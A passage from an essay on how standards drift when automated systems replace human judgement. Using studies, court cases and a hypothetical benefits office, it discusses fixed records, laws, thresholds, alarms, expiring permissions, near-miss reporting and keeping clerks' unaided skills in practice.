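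People who saw the yes-or-no graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference, 0.40 standard deviations, is modest but clear. The yes-or-no group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result held up in replications, including with data from five real lakes, and when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph.

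Part of the reason seems to be that freezing data create an illusion of sudden change. In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw freezing data reported a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although both sets of data changed at a constant rate. A statistical model that looked for sudden shifts produced the same error. In the model, a small rise in temperature could be explained by ordinary variation, but a sudden shift was a natural explanation for the lake freezing less often.

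This makes the method effective but slightly misleading, so Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph where possible. Participants saw the data in one sitting, and the researchers did not measure whether the effect lasted or led anyone to act. People might get used to a lake that never freezes as easily as they get used to warmer winters.

Telling people how gradual decline works has had weaker results. *Cracks in the System*, by Orosz, Salamon and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,175 Hungarian adults. One group read testimonies and expert comments about how authoritarian governments take power in small legal steps. Another read about signs that these governments are weakening, such as insiders defecting and people mocking the leaders. A third read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea as if to a younger person and rated five statements written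 in the style of an authoritarian leader.

The researchers had predicted that the stories of gradual erosion would do more to put people on guard against such statements. In fact, average agreement on a six-point scale was 2.82 in the control group, 2.72 after the stories of erosion and 2.53 after the stories of weakness. Only the last figure differed clearly from the control group. The stories of erosion slightly increased moral outrage at the statements, as well as anger and other negative feelings towards the government. But neither kind of story changed support for a proposed law restricting foreign-funded civil society groups and independent media.

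Orosz and colleagues suggest that after more than a decade of backsliding, Hungarians had already heard a lot about erosion, while stories of weakness gave them hope that things could change. If so, many of them had noticed the decline and needed a reason to think objecting was worthwhile. The stories about erosion explained how it works in general and didn't give people a record of what Hungary's own courts and media used to be like, so the experiment doesn't show that fixed baselines are useless. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards, so the effects may have been brief.

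### What can hold a standard in place?

The easiest measure is to record the starting point. This would take the benefits office a few weeks of staff time, and the office can't test its clerks' unaided skill once they have lost it. The record should contain counts and original files rather than verdicts such as "good service", whose meaning can drift. The evidence that such records change behaviour is mostly indirect, though, and a record is useless if nobody looks at it. The starting point may also have been bad. If the clerks used to turn away foreign applicants, the office shouldn't treat their decisions as the standard.

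A law can also act as a fixed baseline, and courts can enforce it after the public has stopped paying attention. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the job-centre scores in 2018, on the narrow ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the scores. In South Africa, the High Court found the automated vetting of a social grant unconstitutional, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), though the government has appealed. Court cases are slow and expensive, and someone usually has to bring them, as campaign groups did in South Africa.

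Liu and colleagues call for a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. A threshold set in advance turns a slow decline into a yes-or-no question, and it doesn't create an illusion because crossing it is a real event. Setting one takes little effort, but the people who set it can usually move it. The US Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit on federal debt about 80 times since 1960, and AI companies have loosened some of their own safety commitments. The benefits office could require the town council to approve any change and print the old threshold beside the new one in every report. That wouldn't stop a determined council, but residents would at least see that the standard had moved. A threshold can also make everything above it seem fine, so that a fall from 98% to 71% causes no concern.

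Automatic alarms have a different weakness, which is that people learn to ignore them if most are false. Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims a month and makes a serious error in 10 of them. An alarm catches 9 of those errors but also goes off for 2% of the sound decisions. Clerks would get about 209 alarms a month, of which 200 would be false. They would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, and would be right to do so about 96% of the time. Hospitals have this problem on a large scale. In 2013, the nursing researchers Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported that studies had found 72% to 99% of clinical alarms to be false. The remedy is fewer and more accurate alarms, although the office will then miss some errors.

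When a permission expires unless someone renews it, people's attachment to the status quo favors the old arrangement, which returns if nobody acts. But renewal can become routine. When Congress expanded the US government's surveillance powers in 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, with a short gap in 2015, until they lapsed in 2020. For the benefits office, the greater danger is that no clerks who could take over will be left when the permission expires. The council would then renew it however bad the software was.

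Near-miss reporting gives earlier warning, because near misses are far more common than disasters. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers report them, and regulators generally don't punish honest mistakes that people report promptly. Such a system mainly requires staff to read the reports and managers who keep their promise of leniency. But NASA's own shuttle engineers saw many near misses and took them as evidence that the O-rings could survive damage. A fall in reports is also ambiguous, since clerks may be seeing fewer errors or may no longer think them worth reporting. The office could find out which by planting a few known errors each month and counting how many the clerks report.

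Regular practice without the system takes more working time than the other devices, about 2.5% of each clerk's time if they practise for half a day a month. A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests what to practise. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. Their manual control was mostly intact even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Clerks should therefore practise judging difficult claims rather than filling in forms, which they will probably remember how to do.

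Margondai and colleagues also recommend having people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. They cite experiments in which such methods made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but took more effort and were less popular. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that any intervention prevents the long-term loss of skill. Practice can also become a formality, with easy claims and advance notice, and a busy manager will be tempted to cancel it.

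The office could reduce that temptation by making renewal of the expiring permission depend on practice. For example, its permission to use the software for refusals could lapse after two years unless clerks, working without the software, had correctly decided at least 70% of a random sample of claims. A manager who cancelled the practice sessions would then risk losing the software. The council would also have to keep enough clerks to take over if the permission lapsed, or it would have little choice but to lower the pass mark.
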